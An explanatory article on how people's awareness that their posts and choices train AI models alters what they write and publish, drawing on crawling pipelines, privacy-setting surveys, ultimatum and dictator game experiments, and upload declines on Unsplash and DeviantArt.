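# How knowing they are training data changes what people write and do online

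## How do people's posts become AI training data, and who knows it?

Training data are the text, images or recorded choices from which an AI model learns. For the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, much of this material is text from the public web, such as forum threads, blogs, reviews and encyclopedia articles. People mostly wrote it for other people to read. Many of them now know that AI companies collect what they write, and some have responded by taking work down, asking the companies not to collect it, altering their pictures so that a model learns the wrong thing, phrasing web pages so that chatbots will repeat them, or presenting themselves more favorably than they otherwise would. If people write differently because they know about the training, they also change what models learn from the web about what people know, want and think is right.

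How much people's online behavior can change depends first on how their posts get into a model and on how many people know that they do.

### From forum post to model

When someone asks on a public gardening forum why her tomatoes split and another member explains, a crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, may copy the thread. That copy can then become training data. A site can ask crawlers to keep out through a file called robots.txt, but they can ignore it. The nonprofit Common Crawl runs a crawler and gives its archive away; the June 2026 crawl alone holds 2.10 billion pages. By Common Crawl's own account, the archive's central role in AI began in 2019, when Google built a training collection called C4 from a single snapshot of it. A year later, OpenAI reported that most of the training text for its model GPT-3 came from a filtered version of the archive. Model builders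 still rely on such filtered versions, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025). OpenAI also has its own crawler, GPTBot, and tells readers in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that it may train on what they post in a public discussion forum.

Posts can also become training data without a crawler. A forum's owner may license the archive, as Reddit reportedly did to Google, or train a model itself. Meta did the latter in Europe in 2025, announcing that it would use all of adult users' public posts, comments, photos and captions, including past ones, according to the Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025).

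Companies seldom publish what happens next in any detail. An exception is the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and code for its Olmo 3 models along with the models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team started with 252.6 billion web documents from Common Crawl archives up to the end of 2024. Their filters removed spam and adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates cut the number to 9.7 billion, because repeated crawls collect the same pages and many sites copy one another. If the tomato thread existed in three near-identical copies, the team kept the most recently crawled one.

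A program then scored each surviving page for quality. The team had trained that program on examples of good text, including several sets of chatbot conversations and ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from a Reddit forum devoted to plain explanations. A patient answer about tomatoes presumably scores higher than a quarrel about them. The score determines how many times the page appears in the training data. In one example from the team, the bottom 40 percent of pages on a topic are dropped, while the top 5 percent are included seven times. The team also gave science and software far more weight than they have on the web.

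The main training mix included 3.15 billion web documents, which supplied about three quarters of its text. That is just over 1% of the starting figure, which counts many pages repeatedly, but about a third of the distinct pages that passed the filters. So when people withdraw a post, or write one hoping to steer a model, they are acting on material that the developer may discard, as it does most of it, or repeat, using criteria they rarely get to see. OpenAI's pipeline is less open, but OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* describes a similar sequence of collection, filtering, removal of duplicates, more filtering, and then training.

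The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. OpenAI gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model guesses the next word, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the guess better. Over trillions of words and word fragments, these adjustments teach the model grammar, facts about tomatoes, and habits of tone and argument. OpenAI says the finished model keeps no copies of its training text, but also that it removes duplicates partly to lower the risk of a model repeating that text, so some wording can evidently survive. Even so, the model has no entry for the tomato thread that anyone could find and delete. The Hamburg data protection authority told Meta's users that an objection is effective for future training but cannot undo what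 a model has already learned.

A post may be used again in altered form before pretraining ends. Ettinger and colleagues chose Reddit communities on academic subjects and had an OpenAI model rewrite their posts and comments as multiple-choice questions. These questions made up 5.9 percent of the text in a shorter, more selective round of training. Someone's explanation of a theorem thus reached the model as a quiz question that no longer had its author's voice.

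Post-training comes after pretraining and uses selected examples and feedback to set how the finished model behaves. Olmo 3's developers trained it on worked answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then on problems with rewards for doing well. Other AI models generated much of this material. Companies also pay people to write and rate answers. An ordinary forum post is therefore most likely to influence a model during pretraining, and developers can still reinforce or suppress whatever the model learns there.

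Retrieval works differently from training. When someone asks a chatbot about split tomatoes, the system may search the web, fetch the thread and give its text to the model, which uses it for that one answer without changing its parameters. An edit to the thread can affect answers as soon as the system fetches the page again, while an edit meant to affect training has to wait for the next model. The newest pages in Olmo 3's main web collection were close to a year old when the model was released. Crawlers collect pages for both training and retrieval. In TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which uses traffic data from the network company Cloudflare, training accounted for 47.6 percent of AI crawlers' requests, search for 8.3 percent and live fetches on behalf of a user for 3.7 percent. These proportions are rough because Cloudflare has relabeled the categories twice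 since July.

### Chats as training data

Chatbot developers receive users' conversations directly, without needing a crawler to collect them. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default, and that business customers are usually exempt. The conclusion is tentative partly because the researchers' only evidence for Amazon was a notice in the chat window. They also contradict themselves about Google, listing a way to opt out in their summary table but writing in the text that the company offers no clear one.

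Few users are likely to have worked out how the settings differ. As of March 2026, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. It does not train on chats in "Temporary Chat" mode, and it trains on data from business accounts or from programmers' direct connections to the models only if those customers opt in. Until August 2025, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. King and colleagues class the new arrangement as training by default.

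Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that users choose whether their chats are used for training and that "incognito" chats are excluded. It also lists exceptions. The company may use conversations flagged for a safety review to train its safety models. Clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button sends the company the whole conversation, which it may keep for up to five years and use for training. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting* explains that switching training off later keeps a user's chats out of future training runs but doesn't change models already trained on them.

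### Who knows

For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024. The sample was representative by age, sex and ethnicity, and 906 people who used a chatbot at least once a week gave usable answers. Of these, 53.8 percent did not know that their data could be used to improve a model, 35.8 percent knew, and 10.5 percent said they did not believe it happened. Only 14.1 percent knew that they could opt out, while 76.5 percent were unsure whether they could.

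Grosse and Ebert reached regular users at a fairly early date. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49 percent of US adults reported using chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024 on a slightly different question, which suggests that chatbot users are now a broader group. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults in June 2026, including people who never use chatbots, found that 53 percent did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. DuckDuckGo has an interest in the result because it sells privacy and offers a rival chat service. Its figure is close to the British one, but this is probably a coincidence because the questions and populations differed, so the match is not good evidence that awareness stayed the same for two years.

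Both surveys asked about chats. The best evidence on posts is a Gallup Institute survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, which the Austrian privacy group noyb commissioned while it was contesting Meta's plans. Almost 75 percent had heard that Meta meant to train on personal data, and 7 percent wanted it to, according to noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025). Awareness can evidently be high when one company announces a plan and regulators and campaigners argue about it in public. But people who had heard of the plan did not necessarily know that it covered old posts, such as a photo caption from years ago.

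Reddit posts give a partial view of what people do when they find out that their data is used for training. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to sort 575,000 posts about harms from AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. In one category, complaints about training without consent, people wrote of "horror" on learning that their data trained a model, and of opt-out settings that reset themselves after an update. Some were looking for "anti-AI filters" to protect their work. People who post complaints are not a representative sample, so the posts don't show how common such reactions are, but they do show that some people look for a defense after learning about the training. The researchers themselves chose a paid connection to the language model whose terms guaranteed that the Reddit posts would not become training data again.

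### Reflexivity and its older relatives

Reflexivity is people changing their behavior because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that it is being recorded and learned from. For example, an employee may guard her words because she thinks her company account is used for training, even if it is exempt. More than half of weekly users in Grosse and Ebert's survey did not know of the practice, so they could not react to it.

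Social scientists have long suspected that people act differently when they know they are being studied. They call this the Hawthorne effect, after a Western Electric factory near Chicago where, in the 1920s and 1930s, output was said to rise whenever researchers made the lighting brighter or dimmer. Economists who later recovered the lighting data found little of that pattern, so the factory is weak evidence for the effect, but the concern remains. People whose words train a model may care not only about how they look to researchers, as the factory workers might have, but also about the answers the model later gives to millions of strangers.

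Goodhart's law is about incentives. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops working well once it becomes a target. For example, paying schools by test scores leads teachers to teach to the test. The same can happen to web text. If chatbots recommend the paint that forum members praise, paint makers have a reason to write that praise themselves. The Hawthorne effect requires no incentive, only the sense of being watched. Reflexivity can result from either one.

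People respond in three ways. Some withhold their data by deleting posts, publishing less or blocking crawlers. Others corrupt it. They may cloak an image, changing it slightly so that people see little difference but a model learns the wrong thing, or poison the data by planting material meant to damage or steer the model. Still others write to influence what models learn, whether to sell a product, spread a view or appear more virtuous than they are. These categories overlap, since a planted falsehood can be both sabotage and advocacy.

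These responses distort what a model learns in two ways. One is selection, where some kinds of people or work leave the data more than others. Suppose a health forum has 100 members, 20 of them nurses, and 15 of the nurses delete everything they wrote when they hear about AI training. Nurses are now 5 of the 85 members whose posts remain, about 6 percent instead of 20, and a model trained on the forum learns mostly what patients believe, even if every remaining post is sincere. The other is misreporting, where people who stay in the data write or choose differently from how they otherwise would. Suppose ten members discuss whether they would return a lost wallet. Six would, and would normally say so, but nine say it because they know an AI will learn from the thread. The model then learns the wrong proportion even though no one has left. Leaving the data causes selection, while spoiling it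 and writing for influence mostly cause misreporting.

Neither distortion is enough to show that knowing about training was the cause, because AI also changes what people put online in other ways. An illustrator may stop posting because she objects to training or because image generators have taken her commissions. A forum may go quiet because its members now ask a chatbot instead. Posts may grow blander because people draft them with AI. A job applicant who fills a résumé with keywords is responding to the software that will screen him, whether or not it is ever trained on his résumé. Rowe and colleagues found complaints about job loss, automated hiring and training without consent side by side on Reddit, sometimes in a single post. Isolating reflexivity means asking whether a person would act differently if told, with everything else unchanged, that no model would be trained on the result.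 Researchers can test this directly in laboratory experiments. With records of who posted what and when, they can only approximate the test, usually by comparing people's behavior before and after a company announces that it will train on their work, when much else about AI may also be changing.

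## Do people act differently when told their choices will train an AI?

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) randomly assigned players of a bargaining game to two groups. They told one group that an AI would learn from their choices, told the other nothing about training, and compared how the groups played. Because the assignment was random, any difference too large to be explained by chance was probably caused by the message.

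The researchers used the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, both receive the proposed amounts; otherwise, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept $1 out of $10, but responders tend to reject offers below about 30 percent of the total. One prominent explanation is that a stingy offer makes them angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer. Rejections therefore show how much money people will give up over fairness.

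The first experiment had 213 usable participants, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each played 24 rounds as the responder, half with an AI proposer and half with a human one, and received offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers counted $3 or less as unfair. They told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and reminded them in every round with a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 saw no such message or picture.

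The training group rejected more of the unfair offers. The gap was modest, roughly a third of a standard deviation going by the test statistics. If the message had no effect, a gap that large would turn up in about one in a hundred experiments. The two groups treated fair offers alike.

Rejecting an offer also cost participants very little. The researchers drew one round at random and paid 5 percent of what the participant had earned in it. Turning down $3 therefore meant a 1 in 24 chance of losing 15 cents, an expected loss of just over half a cent. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might care less about how the AI is trained if it cost them more, since responders in other studies accept unfair offers more often when the stakes are higher.

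Participants in the first experiment expected to face the AI later for bigger bonuses, so they could have been acting out of self-interest. The second experiment added a group of 107 people who were told the AI would face only other participants. Another 127 expected to face it themselves, and 101 were told nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the uninformed group, by about twice the margin in the first experiment, and did not differ detectably from each other. They also rejected more offers of $4, which the researchers had classed as fair. According to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, the team found similar results in a further version where nobody would face the trained AI.

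In later work, the same team reported the effect across five studies, whether or not participants stood to gain from the AI they trained (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*). Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers also invited people back and told them that this time no AI would learn from their choices. Those who had trained an AI in the first session still played as they had before. The first session took about five minutes, and they returned two or three days later, according to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*.

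The researchers call this a habit, which seems a strong word for something people picked up in five minutes. Participants may have remembered how they played and wanted to be consistent, or they may have decided during the first session what a decent offer was. Any of these explanations would be a problem for a developer who wants a record of ordinary behavior, because people apparently don't return to it when told that the training is over, at least not within a few days.

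### Why people reject more offers

In a later experiment without the picture of a webcam on the screen, participants who were training an AI still gave up money, according to GovTech, so the picture alone doesn't explain the effect. Feeling watched may still have made people behave better, because being told that an AI is learning from your choices also tells you that someone is recording them. Participants in the uninformed groups presumably knew that researchers would see their choices too, but nothing on the screen kept reminding them. A comparison group that saw the words "Offer recorded for research" in every round would help to separate the effect of feeling watched from the effect of training an AI.

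Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. Someone who reads "Offer used to train AI" 24 times could reasonably conclude that the study is about setting a good example. The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. Kool doubts that they felt a strong duty to improve AI. He suggests in WashU's account that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. "They could just be taking the easy way out," he said. On this view, people want to refuse a stingy offer but usually accept it for the money, and training the AI gives them a reason to refuse.

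Hostility toward AI is a less likely cause, because participants in both 2023 experiments accepted offers from AI about as often overall as offers from people.

Participants rejected about as many offers whether the AI would later face them, strangers or, in the version TRIADS describes, nobody. If they were weighing consequences, they should have rejected fewer when the consequences were more remote. The pattern also counts against Treiman and colleagues' other suggestion, that people train a fair AI for others in the hope that others will do the same for them, because no one can return the favor through an AI that nobody will face. The results fit better with the idea that mentioning training triggers a rule of conduct or an impulse.

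Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested more directly whether people calculate, by changing what the AI would learn. In these three experiments, the AI would learn how to respond to offers, and in a later session either the participants or other people would make offers to it. Suppose you expect to make those offers yourself. If you accept $2 out of $10 now, you earn $2 and also teach the AI to settle for $2, so that later you can offer it $2 and keep $8. If you reject the offer, you lose the $2 and train a tougher opponent. Teaching the AI to insist on fairness would reduce your profit, so a player who wants money should accept nearly everything. Participants who were training the AI rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers concluded that people rely on intuition when they train an AI.

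This is good evidence that people weren't calculating how to profit, but weaker evidence that they acted on intuition, because someone who thought hard and decided that an AI ought to refuse insulting offers would make the same choices. It also counts against formal models of strategic data, which usually assume that people who shape what an algorithm learns do so to maximize their own gain.

It is also unclear what participants in the 2023 experiments meant to teach the AI, since nobody told them how it would learn. If they pictured an AI trained to make as much money as possible for itself, rejecting $3 would teach it to offer more, because a rejected offer earns it nothing. It would end up making fair offers without learning anything about fairness. If the AI was instead meant to predict what ordinary people accept, rejecting more offers than usual would be misreporting. For example, if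 50 people in 100 normally accept $3 but only 40 do when they know they are training an AI, the AI would learn that 40 in 100 accept.

The error matters even when people behave better than usual. In an article carried by GovTech, Treiman said people might drive more carefully if they knew they were training a self-driving car. In St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that learned only from careful driving could be more dangerous because the drivers around it would not expect it to stop.

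### When participants could be harmed themselves

In experiments by the economists Victor Klockmann, Alicia von Schenk and Marie Claire Villeval, everyone knew that an algorithm would learn from their choices. The economists instead varied who the results would affect and how much each person's choices counted.

The experimenters used the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides money and the other has no say. The dictator's choices can't be influenced by fear of rejection or a wish to punish an unfair offer, so they show fairly directly how much the dictator values someone else's earnings. First, both players completed five tedious tasks, finding strings of digits in a grid of zeros and ones, so that both had a claim to the money. The dictator then made 30 choices between two ways of dividing points, which the experimenters converted into euros. The selfish option always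 paid the dictator at least as much as the other option.

Those choices then trained a random forest, a standard algorithm that combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. The algorithm predicted what the dictator would choose in a 31st round, and its prediction determined what both players earned in that round. A dictator who had been generous for 30 rounds was therefore likely to earn less in the 31st than one who had been selfish.

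Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, told some dictators in dictator games that their choices would also train the algorithm for a pair of future participants. This did not change their choices. Paying them a bonus of half of what the future dictator earned from the algorithm's decision made no difference either.

Dictators became more egalitarian when the experimenters added a 50 percent chance of swapping the bonuses, so that the present dictator might get the bonus based on the future receiver's earnings. For example, if selfish training leads the algorithm to give the future dictator 900 points and the future receiver 300, the present dictator's bonus is 450 points without the chance of a swap, but equally likely to be 450 or 150 with it. If fairer training leads to a split of 700 and 500, the bonus is equally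 likely to be 350 or 250. The average is 300 in both cases, but the selfish dictator now risks getting only 150. With the possible swap, dictators more often chose the option with the larger total even when it gave them fewer points, and more often chose the generous option when it reduced inequality.

Klockmann and colleagues say that people changed their choices more than they would have if they were only maximizing their expected earnings. They suggest that uncertainty about their future position encourages people to look beyond their own interests. The philosopher John Rawls similarly proposed that people choose a society's rules without knowing their place in it. But a dislike of risk could explain some of the same choices, since the fairer split is also the safer one.

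This result is compatible with the ultimatum experiments, where people gave up money to train an AI that only strangers would face, because the two teams compared different things. Treiman and colleagues compared people who knew about the training with people who didn't. In Klockmann and colleagues' experiments everyone knew, so any effect of simply knowing was present in every group. Both teams also tested whether it matters who will face the algorithm, and their results mostly agree. It mattered little in the ultimatum game, and in the dictator game it mattered only when the dictator might be on the losing side.

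The costs also differed. Participants in the ultimatum game risked pennies and had the satisfaction of punishing someone. Generous participants in the dictator game gave away points, and people in the closely related study described next took home about 14 euros on average.

### One trainer among a hundred

A person who posts on the web is one of many contributors to a model. The economists' other experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), comes closest to recreating that situation. It varied pivotality, meaning how much one person's data determines what the model does. Students from the Frankfurt laboratory's regular pool took part online in the summer of 2020. They played the same game, with 30 choices and an algorithm that made the 31st.

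In one group, each dictator supplied all of the algorithm's training data. In a second, the experimenters pooled each dictator's choices with those of 99 earlier participants, so each person supplied 1 percent of the data. In a third, two dictators each supplied half the data, and the algorithm's decision affected both of their pairs. In a fourth, each dictator again supplied all the data, but the algorithm decided for a different pair of players.

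| Who trained the algorithm | Dictators | Selfish choices, all rounds | Selfish choices where the players' interests conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator alone, for their own pair | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| The dictator alone, for another pair | 30 | 70.9% | 68.5% |
| The dictator and one other | 34 | 77.3% | 80.1% |
| The dictator and 99 others | 29 | 79.2% | 80.3% |

People who trained the algorithm alone chose the selfish option about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 79 percent for people whose choices were pooled with those of 99 others. The gap was 14 points in rounds where the dictator and the receiver benefited from different options.

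Losing influence over the algorithm seems to matter more than losing a financial stake in it. Pooling also breaks the link between a dictator's choices and their own earnings in the last round, so the experimenters included the fourth group to check whether money explained the result. Those dictators had no influence on their own final earnings and complete influence on someone else's, and they behaved like the people who trained an algorithm for themselves.

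The participants' choices suggest that they put less weight on the other player's earnings when other people shared the training. When a dictator is the only trainer, a generous choice tends to cost the dictator twice, once in the current round and again through the algorithm, and it also tends to help the receiver twice. Sharing the training removes both the second cost and the second benefit. Someone who puts a fixed weight on the other player's earnings should therefore make the same choices in both situations, but the participants didn't.

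The economists estimated that weight. In their model, a dictator who is ahead of the receiver values a split as

(1 − β) × dictator's payoff + β × receiver's payoff

where β is the weight on the receiver. It came out at 0.39 for people who trained the algorithm alone for their own pair and 0.25 for those pooled with 99 others. In this model, a dictator gives up a point when the receiver gains more than (1 − β)/β points in return. That works out at about 1.5 points for the sole trainers and about 3 for the pooled ones, so the pooled dictators demanded roughly twice as much good for the same sacrifice.

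Klockmann and colleagues compare this to the bystander effect, the tendency of people to help less when others could help instead. Being one of many lets a person think "if I don't do it, someone else will". Surprisingly, a single partner was enough. Dictators who supplied half of the data were about as selfish as those who supplied 1 percent. If that is right, a person's sense of responsibility drops as soon as they are no longer the only one supplying data, rather than falling steadily as more people join.

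Each group had only about 30 people, however. Based on the standard errors, the true gap between sole trainers and those pooled with 99 others could be anywhere from about 1 to 16 percentage points. The gap remains but becomes less certain when the economists control for age, gender, field of study and semester. With such small samples, the close match between the two groups of sole trainers doesn't prove that money had no influence. The study could also easily have missed a real difference between sharing with one person and sharing with 99.

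The economists also asked dictators what they thought an algorithm would choose after learning from other people. Those who expected it to be more selfish were more selfish themselves, but among the pooled dictators this link was too weak to distinguish from chance. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that the pooled dictators had almost no influence and so needed no excuse for selfishness. That may be right, but the groups are too small to show that the link differed between them. The link could also arise because selfish people assume that others are like them.

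In the journal version of the study, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) report that spreading responsibility led to algorithms that learned to favor selfish decisions.

### One contributor among billions

Web users rarely get a reminder like the one participants in the first ultimatum experiments saw in every round. At best they get a notice, which they can accept without reading. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) tested the effects of such notices. In the first of two experiments, they varied whether people could choose to take part in AI training and whether they could read about how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most people agreed to the training, and most chose not to read about it. Those who read the information rejected more unfair offers, while those who agreed without reading played much like people who knew nothing about any training.

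In *Role Reversals*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Treiman says that "simply introducing the idea of AI" was enough to change behavior. The 2026 results suggest that this holds only if people pay attention to it. In the second experiment, people spent about as long on short notices as on detailed ones and changed their behavior about as much, so adding detail seems to make little difference.

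Because people chose whether to read the notice, part of the gap between readers and non-readers may reflect existing differences between them. Conscientious people, for example, may be more likely both to read notices and to reject unfair offers. Either way, a developer gets data from a minority who changed their behavior and a majority who didn't, and can't tell from the choices alone who is in which group. The data also leave out people who refuse to take part, which adds selection bias.

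This suggests that most people write online as they would have anyway. Many don't know their writing is used for training, and many of those who do probably learned of it from a line in a policy they accepted. The behavior Treiman and colleagues observed is more likely among people who have a reason to keep training in mind, such as artists whose friends discuss it.

Even those people have almost no influence as individuals, because a single post makes up a far smaller share of a language model's training data than the 1 percent that each dictator supplied when choices were pooled. If the dictator results carry over, people who know they are one of billions will take less care over what they teach a model than they would as its only teacher. A gardener has little reason to spend an hour checking her advice about split tomatoes to improve a model, though she may well do it for the person who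 asked.

The economists had no group that was unaware of the training, so it's unknown how these results compare with ordinary behavior. The pooled dictators' 79 percent might be normal, in which case people behave better than usual only when they are the sole trainer. Web text from writers who know about the training would then be close to undistorted. Or the sole trainers' 70 percent might be normal, and sharing the training makes people worse. The ultimatum results slightly support the first reading, because people in those experiments demanded more fairness when they heard about the training. But the researchers in those 2023 experiments didn't say how much each participant's choices would count, and people who read "Offer used to train AI" beside their own decisions may have thought they were the main teacher. An experiment could settle the matter by leaving some people unaware of the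 training and telling others that they are either the only source of data or one of a million.

The dictator game also differs from most online posting in that being generous cost dictators money. Praising honesty on a forum requires no such sacrifice, and other people will see it, so having little influence over a model is no reason to hold back. The pivotality results are most relevant where contributing well takes effort, as with careful answers, corrections and honest reviews. They are much less relevant to moral talk on social media, where the human audience may matter more than any AI.

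Some people online do have a large influence over what a system learns. Treiman told a reporter, in an article carried by GovTech, that she deliberately swipes past certain videos so that her social media feed will show her fewer of them. Because a personalized feed depends heavily on one user's choices, her position is much closer to a sole trainer's than to that of someone whose blog ends up in a web archive. Someone who writes the only detailed page about a rare plant may also have an unusually large effect on a model's output about it, but is unlikely to know.

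People who can influence an AI also won't necessarily use that influence to teach it fairness. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Treiman and colleagues recount that users set out to make it racist, sexist and antisemitic, and that Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Those users could see the results of their efforts the same day, whereas someone who writes a forum post to influence a language model has no practical way to tell whether it made any difference.

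## Do people publish less once their work is used for training?

Participants in the laboratory experiments could change their choices but had little reason to leave, whereas people online can stop posting. The best evidence on whether they do comes from Unsplash, a website where about 360,000 contributors have shared roughly 6 million photographs and illustrations for anyone to use for free. In August 2020, Unsplash released 25,000 of these images with permission to train commercial AI on them, without paying the photographers or letting them opt out. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2025) compares what these photographers uploaded afterward with what similar photographers did.

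### A nearly random selection

Unsplash's head of data science sent the researchers the database query that had picked the images. It selected photographs that were still on the site, that the company's editors had singled out, and that image-recognition software had tagged "nature" with more than 90 percent confidence. More than 25,000 photographs met these conditions, but the query stopped at 25,000 and specified no order, so the database returned whichever ones it could produce fastest. One photographer's mountain lake could therefore be included and another's equally suitable one left out for reasons unrelated to either photographer or their pictures.

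The package contained work by 8,298 photographers. Another 3,754 had eligible photographs but none in the package, and they formed the comparison group.

The researchers needed a comparison group because uploads might have fallen anyway. The difference-in-differences method uses such a group to subtract the changes that would have happened regardless. Suppose photographers in a dataset go from 10 uploads a month to 6, while similar photographers outside it go from 10 to 9. The second group's drop of 1 is an estimate of how much the first group's uploads would have fallen without the dataset. Subtracting it from the first group's drop of 4 gives the dataset's estimated effect, which is 3 fewer uploads a month. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the dataset.

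### What changed on Unsplash

Photographers whose images were in the package had been uploading about 2.9 images a month. After the release, they uploaded 1.1 fewer a month than the comparison group's trend would predict, a drop of 38 percent, which the researchers round to 40. The gap between the two groups had stayed about the same in the 18 months before the release.

They also left slightly more often. By May 2023, about 4.5 percent of their accounts had disappeared, compared with 3.8 percent in the comparison group, according to the study's table (a sentence in the text swaps the two rates). Few people removed the images, and those in the package were about 2 percentage points more likely than the comparison images to still be online. Deleting them would have achieved little, because Unsplash's license continues after a photographer removes an image, and the researchers needed only 21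 minutes to download the whole package.

Photographers with more money at stake seem to have reacted more strongly. Those who advertised themselves for hire on their profiles cut back by about 1.6 uploads a month, compared with 0.7 for the others. Those with professional equipment also cut back more, although the definition was loose enough to cover almost anyone with a Canon or Nikon camera. The overall drop grew from 34 percent to 49 percent after August 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion became publicly available. Photographers in the package were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a program whose terms forbid AI training. But the program pays, so some may have joined for the money.

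The researchers could also follow 1,084 photographers on Instagram. In this smaller sample, those in the package cut back on Unsplash but posted as much as before on Instagram. They had apparently neither given up photography nor moved their work to Instagram.

The new uploads also became more repetitive. The researchers used keywords, about ten per image on average, to measure how closely each upload resembled the images already on the site a year before the release. New uploads from photographers in the package were about 5 percent more similar to the average existing image than the comparison group's trend would predict. They also had 14 to 29 percent more close matches, depending on how strictly the researchers defined a match.

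Individual photographers hardly changed their subjects, however. When the researchers compared each photographer's new work with their earlier work, the rise in average similarity shrank to about 2 percent, and they could no longer detect a rise in close matches. Most of the change came from selection, as photographers of less common subjects left or slowed down and the rest supplied more of the new material.

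The first version of the study, *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, reports the same 40 percent drop in uploads but much smaller changes in content, with a 4 percent loss of variety and a 2.5 percent rise in repetition. Those figures are for the whole collection over three years, while those in the May 2025 version are for the average affected upload. The older figures still circulate, for example in *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a 2026 summary by the business school Esade.

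The package included only about 4 percent of Unsplash's contributors, so Peukert and colleagues estimate that it reduced uploads to the whole site by about 2 percent. They calculate that opening the entire collection to commercial training would have cut uploads by 39 percent, although they write "half" in their introduction. The calculation assumes that everyone would react as strongly as the photographers in the package, who were unusually active and whose work the editors had already selected. People who rarely upload may not care.

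### How large was the drop?

The photographs were chosen almost at random, so photographers with more eligible photographs were more likely to have one in the package. That probably explains why photographers in the package had been uploading about three images a month, while those in the comparison group had been uploading about one.

This gap in upload rates can distort the result. Suppose uploads had halved in both groups for reasons unrelated to AI. Photographers in the package would have gone from 3 uploads a month to 1.5, and the others from 1 to 0.5. Difference-in-differences would then show a loss of one image a month, close to the published estimate of 1.1, even though nobody had reacted to the dataset.

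Comparing percentage changes avoids this problem. In the first version, Peukert and colleagues used a Poisson regression, a standard method for analyzing counts, to make this comparison and found no detectable decline across all photographers. When they left out the most prolific 5 or 10 percent, the package appeared to reduce uploads by about 16 or 18 percent. They consider their main result broadly robust and note that a few very heavy uploaders can sway the Poisson estimates. In the 2025 version, they also reweighted the comparison and still found a loss of about 1.1 uploads a month. A decline therefore seems likely, at least among ordinary contributors, but 40 percent may well be too high.

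It's also unclear how many photographers knew that their work was in the package. Unsplash announced the release on its blog and in a newsletter that members receive by default, but it didn't ask for consent, and the researchers never asked photographers why they cut back. They infer that photographers knew because those with several images in the package reduced their uploads by 45 percent, compared with 22 percent for those with one. But those with several images had been uploading 5.1 a month, compared with 1.4 for the others, so the same distortion could account for much of the difference.

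The study underestimates the effect of training if people in the comparison group also objected and cut back, though the researchers found no sign that they did. Their images were in a second dataset that Unsplash released at the same time, which covered every image on the site and was available to approved applicants for noncommercial research. The study therefore measures the effect of easy commercial use on top of restricted research use.

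### When an image generator arrives at the same time

For the first two years after Unsplash's release, image generators were too weak or too hard to access to threaten many photographers. On the art site DeviantArt, by contrast, the threat arrived at the same time as the training. On November 11, 2022, DeviantArt launched an image generator called DreamUp and included every artwork on the site in its training data by default. Artists protested, and the company reversed the default after two days.

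*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) followed 4,947 DeviantArt artists who did not use AI themselves. Of these, 4,388 made digital art and 559 made crafts such as jewelry, dolls and woodwork. After DreamUp arrived, the digital artists published 21 percent fewer works than the craft artists' trend would predict, according to a Poisson regression. An ordinary regression puts the drop at 12 percent, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The data leave out artists who had closed their accounts before Lin collected it, so the real drop may be larger.

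DreamUp's default applied to photographs of handmade dolls as much as to digital paintings, so Lin is comparing artists whose work AI could easily imitate with artists whose work it couldn't, under the same training policy. The digital artists may have objected to the training, feared the competition or been angry at DeviantArt, and all three reasons arose within a few days. The estimate covers the period up to December 2023, nearly all of it after the company had reversed the default, so either artists no longer trusted DeviantArt or something other than the default was keeping them away.

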